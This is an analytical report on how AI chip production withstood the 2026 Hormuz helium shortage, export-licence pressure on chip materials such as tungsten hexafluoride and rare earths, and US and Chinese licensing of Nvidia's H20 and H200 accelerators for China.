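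### What the Hormuz closure took away

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran responded by threatening ships in the strait. On 2 March, Iranian drones and missiles struck Ras Laffan, the industrial complex that has most of Qatar's LNG and helium plants. QatarEnergy, the state company, declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control prevented it from meeting its contracts. Kara reports that the company expected full repairs to take three to five years.

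Only 15 loaded LNG carriers had left the Gulf by mid-June, according to shipping data in Gnana and Rahman's *Gulf LNG carriers plan Hormuz departure as US-Iran deal nears* (2026). Before the war, Qatar alone sent out more than two a day. Hopes of a US-Iran deal brought tankers back briefly, but on 7 July an attack hit the Qatari tanker Al Rekayyat in the Strait of Hormuz. The next Qatari cargo got through only at the end of the month, according to The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026). In August, tracking data showed no Qatari LNG passing through the strait, although MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) notes that some ships may have crossed with their transponders off.

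Traffic picked up in September. By 10 November, Qatar was loading about half as much LNG as before the war, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). Helium supply did not necessarily recover as much. Helium comes from natural gas processing but needs its own plants, some of which the strikes damaged, and it travels in insulated containers on ordinary cargo ships. In early November, Marketplace still described about 30% of world helium supply as cut off.

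Taiwan kept its power on throughout the Middle East conflict. In April, its government said it had secured enough LNG to last at least until May and was seeking more from other regions. On 27 July, after the conflict had spread to the Red Sea, the government brought forward its planning for winter fuel, but supply was still stable, according to *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026).

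### How chipmakers replaced their helium

Import figures suggested that Taiwan was badly exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) found that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. *Strait of Hormuz Closure* (2026), by the American energy research foundation EPRINC, reports that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers got up to 50% of their helium from Qatar. These figures aren't directly comparable, because "rare gases" includes neon and others, and not all of a country's imports go to chip factories. Kara puts South Korea's share from Qatar at 64.7%.

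Helium prices had doubled by late March, when EPRINC put the usual contract range at $350 to $750 per thousand cubic feet. Long-term contracts delayed the increase for many chipmakers. In June, Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced it would raise helium prices by more than 30% on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

In April, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors that the company bought helium and hydrogen from several suppliers in different regions and had safety stock on hand (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He expected no near-term effect on operations, though higher prices for gases and chemicals might reduce profit. He did not say how large the safety stock was.

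*The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) reports that TSMC also recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses. If so, TSMC needs to buy only 10% to 20% of the helium it uses, and a tank that would last a week without recycling would last five to ten weeks.

Accounts of South Korean chipmakers' inventories conflict. SK Hynix said in March that it had "sufficient inventory" and almost no chance of being affected. Hutcheson writes that both SK Hynix and Samsung had reported limited inventory, but that by mid-May this did not seem to have mattered. Samsung had American suppliers and was expanding its own recycling system. Oninvest's *Key supplier Nvidia quintuples profits despite war and raw material shortages* reports that SK Hynix executives credited a wider pool of suppliers for the small impact.

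By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to customs data reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Asian chipmakers had reduced their dependence on Qatar by relying more on the United States, a risk that Wang raised two weeks later in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026).

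Some smaller buyers had a harder time. Polar Semiconductor, which has a factory in Minnesota, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, expected the shortage to cut its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026.

### Did chip output fall?

TSMC's output almost certainly rose. Its revenue grew every quarter, and in the third it beat the top of the company's own forecast.

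| Quarter of 2026 | TSMC's revenue forecast | Actual revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Slightly lower than the result | $35.9bn | 66.2% |
| April–June | $39.0–40.2bn | $40.2bn | 67.7% |
| July–September | $44.6–45.8bn | $46.7bn | 66.4% |
| October–December | $52.3–54.3bn | Not yet reported | 65–67% (forecast) |

The first-half figures come from the April call and TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The third-quarter figures and the latest forecast are in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

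Higher prices can raise revenue even when output doesn't grow, but TSMC also reported using more of its factory capacity in both of the first two quarters, and TrendForce's estimates of 3 nm wafer starts kept rising. A 3 nm wafer takes three to four months to make, so most of those TSMC sold between July and September had entered the factory after the strikes on Ras Laffan.

The cost was too small to distinguish from other changes in TSMC's margin. The margin slipped in the third quarter because TSMC was shipping more 2 nm chips, which are less profitable while production is new, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). In July, neither Huang nor C. C. Wei, the chief executive, mentioned helium or energy supply in his prepared remarks.

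The evidence for HBM is thinner. SK Hynix's revenue reached 52.6 trillion won in the first quarter, 198% more than a year earlier, according to Digital Today (2026), and the company set another sales record in the second. But prices were rising fast because AI demand had already made memory scarce, as SK Hynix explained in Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Rebuts 'AI Investment Slowdown' Concerns*. HBM also takes more than six months to make, so most of the stacks that SK Hynix sold by the end of June must have been in production before the war, and their sales could not yet reflect a cut in new wafers.

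Other evidence is consistent with TSMC's results. Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production after ten weeks. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. The helium shortage probably didn't reduce HBM output, but this is less certain than the conclusion about processors.

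### How the forecasts fared

In March, Tom's Hardware's *The ongoing Strait of Hormuz blockage will impact the semiconductor and AI* suggested that a helium shortage lasting more than two weeks could cause significant problems for chip factories. At the end of March, heise's *Blocked Strait of Hormuz* cited a New York Times report that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could struggle to keep production lines running. The think tank ORF Middle East warned that the memory shortage could deepen, but noted that long-term contracts and several years of oversupply would soften the impact in the first months.

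G. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights expected almost no effect on chip sales. In *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect* (2026), he compared sales after nine earlier disasters with their five-year moving average. One of those disasters had removed half the world's capacity for packaging materials. Over the twelve months after the disasters, sales were on average slightly above the moving average. Unit shipments were also about half a percent higher, so rising prices alone don't explain the result.

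The comparison covers only nine cases, and Hutcheson acknowledged that the monthly differences could be noise. The moving average is also centred on the disaster and includes the months afterwards, so a long slump would lower the baseline used to detect the slump. He credited the industry's record to the skill of its supply managers. The forecast was right about 2026, but the managers would have achieved less if helium had not been for sale elsewhere.

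Kara's forecast of 9 June was the most specific of the pessimistic ones. Kara wrote that factories in East Asia had started the war with 60 to 90 days of helium and had nearly used it up by late May. Kara predicted that chipmakers would have to ration production within 90 days, favouring AI hardware, and that a shortage of finished accelerators was likely within three to twelve months. TSMC's third-quarter results are hard to reconcile with the predicted rationing. The shortage could still occur by June 2027, but each good quarter makes it less likely because accelerators are sold well after production of their wafers begins.

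Stocks of 60 to 90 days would have run out by the end of May only if nothing had replaced the lost deliveries. Kara mentions that processor factories were importing American gas, but gives this little weight. In the forecast, part of the shortage also comes from helium boiling off while ships took the long route around Africa. But a container stuck inside the Gulf has to pass Hormuz before it can take that route.

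The size of the helium market mattered more to chip factories than how much helium was in storage. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, while chip factories used between 17% and 24% of it (the lower figure, from EPRINC, even includes flat screens and optical fibre). The remaining supply was therefore about three to four times what chipmakers needed. They had to outbid hospitals, laboratories and balloon sellers for it, which a company with a gross margin of 66% could afford to do.

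### Gelsinger's warning and Taiwan's reply

In July, Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that China could cut off Taiwan's energy. He said the resulting blackout would damage the world economy more than the Great Depression did, according to TechNews' *Pat Gelsinger 持續示警晶片對台灣依賴風險，還指英特爾該讓有技術背景者領導* (2026). 何's *前英特爾執行長示警台灣能源風險 經濟部：半導體供應鏈具高度韌性* (2026) reports that he also said a chip factory that stops usually needs at least 90 days to recover.

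Taiwan's economics ministry replied on 19 July that the island's chip supply had never been completely interrupted, and that its companies had sped up deliveries during past global shortages (中央社, *駁季辛格示警 經濟部：台灣能源及供應鏈韌性高*, 2026). It also pointed to how quickly factories had restarted after major earthquakes.

The ministry's examples show that TSMC can recover quickly from a shock, but Gelsinger was describing a continuing shortage. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours. But an earthquake doesn't stop fuel deliveries, and the factories had power for the restart.

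His figure of 90 days is plausible for a long, uncontrolled blackout, since 13 minutes without power disrupted Yokkaichi for a month, but it looks too long for a planned shutdown with power restored on schedule. His comparison with the Depression is harder to support. World output fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932, well above the first-year loss that Bloomberg Economics expects from even a war over Taiwan.

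### What carries over to a quarantine of Taiwan

Helium stocks and recycling would work as well in a quarantine as they did in 2026, but new suppliers would help only if their ships could reach Taiwan. Some liquid helium could be flown in in small containers, and recycling would reduce the amount needed, so a helium shortage would probably not be the first thing to stop the factories.

Gas would be a much bigger problem. When Qatar's cargoes stopped, Taiwan could buy from sellers whose ships never went near Hormuz. In a quarantine, tankers from Australia, the United States and Qatar would all have to pass the same Chinese patrols to reach one of three terminals. The oldest, Yongan, is in Kaohsiung, the city that CSIS's limited quarantine focuses on. Taiwan coped with the Hormuz closure partly by outbidding other importers, but paying more would help little if tankers couldn't unload.

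China could let fuel tankers through so that the operation still looked like customs enforcement. Even then, some shipowners might stay away. Qatari LNG traffic stopped for three weeks after the attack on the Al Rekayyat and was still very light a month later. A coast guard boarding is far less frightening than an armed attack, so the reaction off Taiwan should be milder. But Taiwan has only 11 days of gas stored, so it could not wait three weeks for shipowners to return.

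The government's best remaining option would be to ration electricity and protect the chip factories' supply. In principle there would be enough for them, because TSMC uses around a tenth of Taiwan's power, and coal, oil and renewables could meet about half of normal demand until the coal ran out. Even in the CSIS wargame in which electricity output fell to 35% of normal, the remaining output would be several times what TSMC needs.

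Besides electricity, the factories need water, nitrogen, chemicals and several thousand suppliers and staff, all of which depend on electricity too. A grid that has lost a large share of its power stations is more likely to fail suddenly, and a few minutes without power can spoil wafers. The government would also have to cut power to homes so that TSMC could keep exporting. It might do so for a few weeks, since chips give other countries a reason to help, but the policy would be difficult to sustain.

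South Korea's memory factories could keep running because their fuel and gases would still arrive. But they send much of their HBM to Taiwan for packaging, and those stacks would pile up if TSMC's packaging plants had no power.

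## Can a country stop chip production by withholding materials and parts?

A government that controls most of the world's supply of a material can disrupt foreign factories without intercepting ships, by requiring export licences and granting too few. Japan and China have both put this kind of pressure on the electronics industry since 2019. Car plants stopped production as a result, but no leading chip factory has reported a stoppage. The case that has come closest to causing one is China's withholding of tungsten from Japan, which began in early 2026 and continues. Japanese companies make about a quarter of the world's supply of a tungsten-based gas that chipmakers cannot easily replace.

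### How a licence works as a partial embargo

Licensing begins with a list of controlled goods, usually "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. To export a listed item, a company has to apply to the government and attach the contract, the technical details and a statement from the end user, the company that will finally use the goods. The end user states what it will make with them and promises not to pass them on. China's commerce ministry then has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide. The wait can be longer because time spent consulting experts or checking the buyer doesn't count.

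Even if a ministry approves every application, a new rule can therefore stop exports for nine weeks, because no exporter has a licence when it takes effect. A factory with six weeks of stock and no other supplier would run out for the last three. After that, the ministry controls the flow by how much it approves. Ten weeks of stock will last 40 weeks if the ministry lets through three-quarters of what a factory uses, but only about 13 if it lets through a quarter.

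Officials can usually hold up exports without refusing a licence. They can ask for more documents, question the buyer about its own customers, or just not reply. The government can then truthfully say it has banned nothing, and the targeted country has no ban that names it and no start date to cite in a complaint. World Trade Organization rules prohibit most export bans but make an exception for national security, and a licence system is easier to defend under that exception than a ban. The government can also reverse course more easily, because it can approve the waiting applications without announcing that it has backed down.

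When a country withholds a material, its own exporters lose sales, their customers look for other suppliers, and the restriction has little effect until stocks run low. But the government learns from the end-user statements which foreign factories depend on the material and roughly how much they need.

### Japan's controls on South Korea in 2019

On 1 July 2019, Japan announced that from 4 July exporters would need a separate licence for each contract to sell three chemicals to South Korea. The rule covered hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for displays. Japan cited security and lax South Korean export controls. South Korea saw the rule as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans forced to work for them before 1945.

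South Korea was then buying more than 90% of its photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan, and a little over 40% of its hydrogen fluoride. Licence reviews could take 90 days, and SK Hynix said it had less than three months of stock. In August, Japan exported no hydrogen fluoride to South Korea. But it granted the first licence for photoresist early that month, the first for hydrogen fluoride gas at the end of the month, and the first for liquid hydrogen fluoride in November. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix stopped a production line.

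Samsung got some photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, which the rule didn't cover. South Korean chemical companies expanded their own production of hydrogen fluoride, and imports of it from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. That hurt Japanese suppliers. Stella Chemifa, one of the largest, reported an 88% fall in operating profit for the quarter to September 2019. Photoresist was harder to copy, and South Korea kept buying most of it from Japan.

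South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization and threatened to end an intelligence-sharing agreement, while South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean government proposed a way to settle the compensation dispute. If the controls contributed to that proposal, it took almost four years.

### Gallium and germanium since 2023

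China announced on 3 July 2023 that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. It refined about 98% of the world's new gallium and 60% of its germanium. Exporters hurried shipments out in July, and recorded exports of both metals fell to zero in August. The commerce ministry said on 21 September that it had approved some applications, and shipments resumed.

In December 2024, a day after Washington widened its own chip controls, Beijing tightened its export controls by banning sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) describes these exports as "not to be permitted in principle". Prices outside China rose steeply, but no large chipmaker reported halting production for lack of gallium or germanium.

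Withholding gallium and germanium does little to stop AI chip production, mainly because processors and memory consist mostly of silicon. Gallium goes into radio chips, power converters and the lasers that carry data between servers. Factories use a little germanium in advanced transistors, but they could get it from Canada and Belgium or from recycled scrap.

Other countries can also produce gallium without opening new mines, because it is a by-product of refining aluminium ore. Pao (2026) reports in *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* that the US Department of Defense is putting $174 million into a plant at an Australian refinery that should produce 100 tonnes of gallium a year. American industry uses only around 20 tonnes a year. Pao found that in the meantime chipmakers in the United States and Britain could still get enough critical minerals, though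 with more paperwork and at higher prices.

### Rare earths in 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in powerful magnets. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them, and magnets containing them, to any country. By May, China's magnet exports were 74% lower than a year before. European car-parts makers said that China had approved only about a quarter of their several hundred licence applications.

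Car factories ran short of magnets within weeks. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software, jet engine parts and ethane, a gas that Chinese plastics makers need. The United States and China reached a deal in London in June, and Washington lifted those restrictions. By August, China was exporting more magnets than a year earlier.

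On 9 October, China announced a second set of rules that targeted chips much more directly. It added five rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign-made goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Chinese officials would decide case by case whether such goods could go to factories making processors at 14 nm or below or memory with 256 or more layers, or to companies making the equipment those factories use. The processors in all leading accelerators fall within the 14 nm limit. Taken literally, the rule would have let Beijing decide whether a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could ship a machine to TSMC.

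China's October rules were never fully tested, because China suspended them for a year before most of them had taken effect. The suspension was part of a truce that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in South Korea on 30 October, after Trump had threatened an extra 100% tariff. The rules would have been difficult to enforce, because Chinese officials can't inspect a factory in the Netherlands. But they could have punished toolmakers that ignored the rules by cutting off their supplies or their sales in China.

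### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a company based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which cost a few cents each. A car may contain hundreds of them. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain. About 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, southern China, that cuts the wafers into chips, then packages and tests them, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

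The Dutch government gave itself power over decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia on 30 September 2025, saying it feared that production and knowledge would leave Europe. On 4 October, China barred Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary from exporting finished chips. Honda halted a plant in Mexico on 28 October and cut output in the United States and Canada. It later estimated the cost at about 150 billion yen, or $1 billion. Carmakers could find similar chips elsewhere, but they had to test and approve them first, and many had only a few weeks of stock.

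China began exempting civilian shipments in early November, shortly after its truce with Washington, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. By then, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the two halves of the company have been separating ever since. *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (2026), an article on a Chinese state website, reports that the Chinese side announced in August 2026 that it had moved almost entirely to Chinese wafers and had shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months.

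That is a smaller recovery than it sounds, because Nexperia sold more than 100 billion chips a year before the dispute, and Dongguan's 70% share would have come to at least 64 billion in eleven months. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch side was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly setting up a competing supply chain.

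### What happened to the suspended Chinese controls

China has extended both suspensions, but only by two months each. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension of the October rare-earth rules was due to expire, the commerce ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, the ministry extended the suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to Xinhua.

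Older restrictions still apply during the suspension. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that exporters still need licences for gallium and germanium, and that China's ban on supplying American military users stayed in place throughout. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) adds that the April 2025 licence requirements for seven rare earths remain in force. Global Rift is a small newsletter, but China's treatment of Japan this year supports the point.

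The short extensions make the threat easier to renew because Beijing can restore the October rules by letting the suspension expire, without announcing anything new.

### Have China's restrictions on Japan reached chip materials?

Countries have withheld tungsten to apply political pressure. In November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japanese forces might become involved in a war over Taiwan. In January 2026, China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan without saying which goods it meant, according to *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* (Chavez, 2026). In June, it barred exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list. According to *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026), China said it put the second group on the list because it could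 not verify their end users and end uses.

Trade figures show that China's pressure on Japan is selective. Between January and May 2026, China exported no dysprosium or terbium metal to Japan and almost no yttrium, but it continued to export light rare earths (The Straits Times, *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan*, 2026). Gallium shipments stopped for four months and then resumed (Nurmamat, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*, 2026).

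Japan's tungsten imports fell the most. Its imports of ammonium paratungstate, one of the main raw materials, dropped from 688 tonnes in 2024 to 158 in 2025 and almost nothing in 2026, according to iNews24's *수입 막혔다고 '공구 재활용'까지?* (2026). Most of that decline came before the dispute was two months old. China had required licences for tungsten since February 2025, so it could already restrict supplies to Japan when relations broke down.

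Chipmakers need tungsten hexafluoride gas to make processors, HBM and flash memory. The gas deposits tungsten in tiny vertical holes to connect the layers of a chip. Two Japanese companies, Kanto Denka and Central Glass, can make 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes of the world's 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year, according to *日本两厂7月停产在即，芯片制造关键气体六氟化钨价格暴涨200%* (赵, 2026). They bought nearly all their tungsten powder from China, which exported no high-purity powder to Japan from February to April.

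*Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) reports that by June tungsten hexafluoride gas cost three times as much as a year earlier, and that both companies had warned Samsung and the foundry DB HiTek of possible disruption. Several outlets then reported that the two companies would permanently stop production in July. Huxiu's *日本停产六氟化钨反转？* (2026) traced that story to a Korean trade report that had described only planned cuts. On 8 June, Kanto Denka told investors that it could still get tungsten from China, other countries and recycling, and did not expect to stop production.

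Central Glass seems to have been in more trouble. In July, after reports that Central Glass was running out, TSMC said it expected no effect on its operations because it had several suppliers, according to iFeng's *日本半导体大厂受中国制裁停产重要材料* (2026). TSMC's record sales in the following quarter are consistent with this but don't rule out a later shortage. *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (Liu, 2026) reports that the market was still tight in September, partly because memory makers were expanding so fast. So far, the restrictions have raised the price of a chip material and hurt one group of suppliers, but there has been no measured loss of chips.

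China has also put pressure on Japan's sales of chip chemicals. Since 8 September, Chinese importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, which chipmakers use to form thin films, have had to pay deposits of up to 99.2%, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Japanese producers lose customers as a result, but more of the chemical is left for factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

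### Why carmakers stopped and chipmakers did not

Honda halted its Mexican plant 24 days after China's order on Nexperia, and Ford and Suzuki stopped within about two months of the magnet rule. None of these parts was especially advanced, but carmakers kept little stock of any of them and couldn't fit a replacement without testing it first.

Chipmakers also have to test new materials, often for many months, but they can afford to prepare. Chemicals are a small part of the cost of a $20,000 wafer, so holding a few months' stock costs little compared with an idle factory. Chipmakers also usually approve more than one supplier in advance. In 2019, South Korean chipmakers kept producing until licences arrived by using their stocks and alternative suppliers, including Samsung's Belgian source.

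Paying more helps chipmakers only while someone else has the material to sell. At the June price, the world's annual supply of tungsten hexafluoride would cost a little over $2 billion, less than TSMC's average weekly revenue in that quarter. Chipmakers could outbid other users for helium, but nearly all tungsten hexafluoride already goes to chipmakers, so in a severe shortage they would have to outbid each other. Makers of accelerators and HBM could probably pay the most, and production of cheaper flash memory would be cut first.

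The target's ability to retaliate seems to affect how long the pressure lasts. The United States could withhold chip-design software and threaten tariffs, and it got relief from the April controls in about ten weeks and from the October controls in three weeks. South Korea had less to threaten Japan with and waited nearly four years. Japan has now faced Chinese restrictions for about a year. It could retaliate strongly by withholding photoresist, but its companies would lose one of their largest markets and risk further Chinese controls. Four or five cases are too few to prove that retaliation shortens the pressure, especially as the United States and China were negotiating over many other issues at the same time.

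### Which inputs to AI accelerators are most exposed?

An input puts chip production at risk when one country dominates its supply, chipmakers would run out of stock before they could approve a replacement, and that country's government has a reason to withhold the input.

| Input | Where supply is concentrated | Obstacle to replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Tungsten hexafluoride | China for the powder; China, South Korea and Japan for the gas | 18–24 months to build and approve new capacity |
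| Yttrium, for coatings inside etching machines | China | Few refiners elsewhere, and coated parts wear out |
| Photoresist for the finest patterns | Japan | Each factory tunes its process to a particular resist |
| Insulating film and glass cloth for the base under the chip | Japan | One company dominates each |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines and their spare parts | Netherlands | ASML is the only maker |
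| Circuit boards and small power parts for servers | China, Taiwan and others | Buyers must test each new part |

ASML's machines and Japanese photoresist are the hardest of these to replace. But the Dutch and Japanese governments want Taiwan's factories to keep running, and their companies depend on sales to those factories. Either country is unlikely to cut off supplies except as part of a much larger political break.

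Tungsten hexafluoride best fits the dangerous pattern, because China dominates the supply of its raw material and has already withheld that material from Japan. Huxiu reports that molybdenum, the metal most often proposed as a substitute, will replace less than 0.4% of annual demand for the gas by 2027. A shortage of accelerators would most likely start with a shortage of South Korean memory, since Samsung was among the customers that the Japanese gas makers warned.

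Chipmakers can replace some of the lost Japanese gas by buying from Chinese producers, and Huxiu says the leading producers already supply TSMC and Micron. That would ease the immediate shortage but leave chipmakers dependent on China for the finished gas as well as the powder. To stop production outright, Beijing would have to withhold both the gas and the powder from Taiwan and South Korea, and its gas makers would lose the export business they have just won.

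A yttrium cutoff would take longer to have an effect, because a factory can run its etching machines until the coated parts wear out. The risk from losing the cheap parts in servers is harder to judge. Boards and power components seldom appear on lists of critical materials, and the same was true of Nexperia's transistors before October 2025. A shortage of these parts would leave finished accelerators in a warehouse, just as the transistor shortage left cars unfinished, but server makers have more money than carmakers to buy up stock and pay for quick testing.

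## What happens to AI developers when chips need an export licence?

The United States has required licences for sales of leading AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese AI developers have been short of compute ever since. They have coped by renting chips in other countries, buying smuggled ones and moving some of their work to Chinese chips. They still release strong models, but they have far less compute than American developers to train new ones and serve users.

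The Chinese government has also interrupted this trade. When the United States eased its export rules in 2025 and again in 2026, China kept most of the permitted chips out both times. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping to China even though it held licences.

### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that issues these licences, sorts chips mainly by a score called total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

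The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold for data centre chips at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. It also covered some slower chips with high performance for their area, because buyers could otherwise link many small chips to get the same computing power. The rules apply to accelerators made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

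For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to export advanced chips to China with a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this in January with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of at least 54,000, so BIS would still normally refuse it.

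The January rule sets strict conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter has to show that sales to China won't delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need. Shipments of a chip model to China can't exceed half its shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States before it can go to China. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too.

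### The H20: approved, then unwanted

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just outside the 2023 rule. Its TPP was about 2,370, below the 2,400 threshold for a lower tier of controls. But it had more memory bandwidth than the much faster H100. Bandwidth matters a lot for inference (running a trained model to answer users), so the H20 was more useful than you would expect from its TPP.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that its H20 chip now needed an export licence. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter and could not deliver another $2.5 billion. It wrote off $4.5 billion for chips it had in stock and supplies it had promised to buy.

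Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the following quarter. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that the company did sell about $650 million worth to buyers outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the write-down. The licence requirement had kept those chips from Chinese developers, but other developers could still use them.

In July 2025, the US government reversed its position on H20 sales to China, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from them. By then, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security "backdoors" in the chip, which the company denied having built. The regulators also discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. From August to October, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s.

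### The H200: approved, blocked, then withdrawn

In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, if the government received 25% of the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge a tariff when the chips enter the US on their way from Taiwan to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this as an arrangement that Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang worked out together.

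The Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD accelerators for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Companies had asked for more than 3.4 million. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

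Few of the approved chips arrived. In May, Reuters found that about ten Chinese companies had US clearance but none had received an H200. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) adds in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Kessler was counting exports to Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

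Beijing was the main obstacle, refusing most deliveries until August, when it began to issue import licences case by case and ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant Hong Kong for many of these chips, and Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

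Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. The requirement to keep H200s off the mainland fits this explanation, because it lets Chinese companies have some extra compute while leaving mainland data centres to Chinese chips.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China between August and October, but has since stopped selling them and has left them out of its sales forecasts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number Washington had approved by May.

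| Period | US policy | Chinese policy | Nvidia's licensed or permitted sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to 9 April 2025 | No licence needed for H20 | Purchases allowed | $4.6bn |
| May to July 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Purchases allowed | None in China |
| August to October 2025 | H20 licensed for 15% of revenue | Purchases discouraged | About $50m |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | H200 allowed for 25% | Most deliveries refused | Very few chips |
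| August to October 2026 | H200 still allowed | Case-by-case import licences | $2.4bn |
| Since November 2026 | H200 still eligible | Still restrictive | None; Nvidia has stopped |

Nvidia decided to withdraw amid a scandal in Washington over smuggled chips and Huang's personal conduct, and it set up a board committee on national security the same day. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said demand for newer chips would make up for the lost sales.

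### How far behind is Chinese supply?

Chinese factories cannot make nearly enough accelerators to replace the missing ones. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei, China's largest accelerator designer, planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The 910C is slower than an H200.

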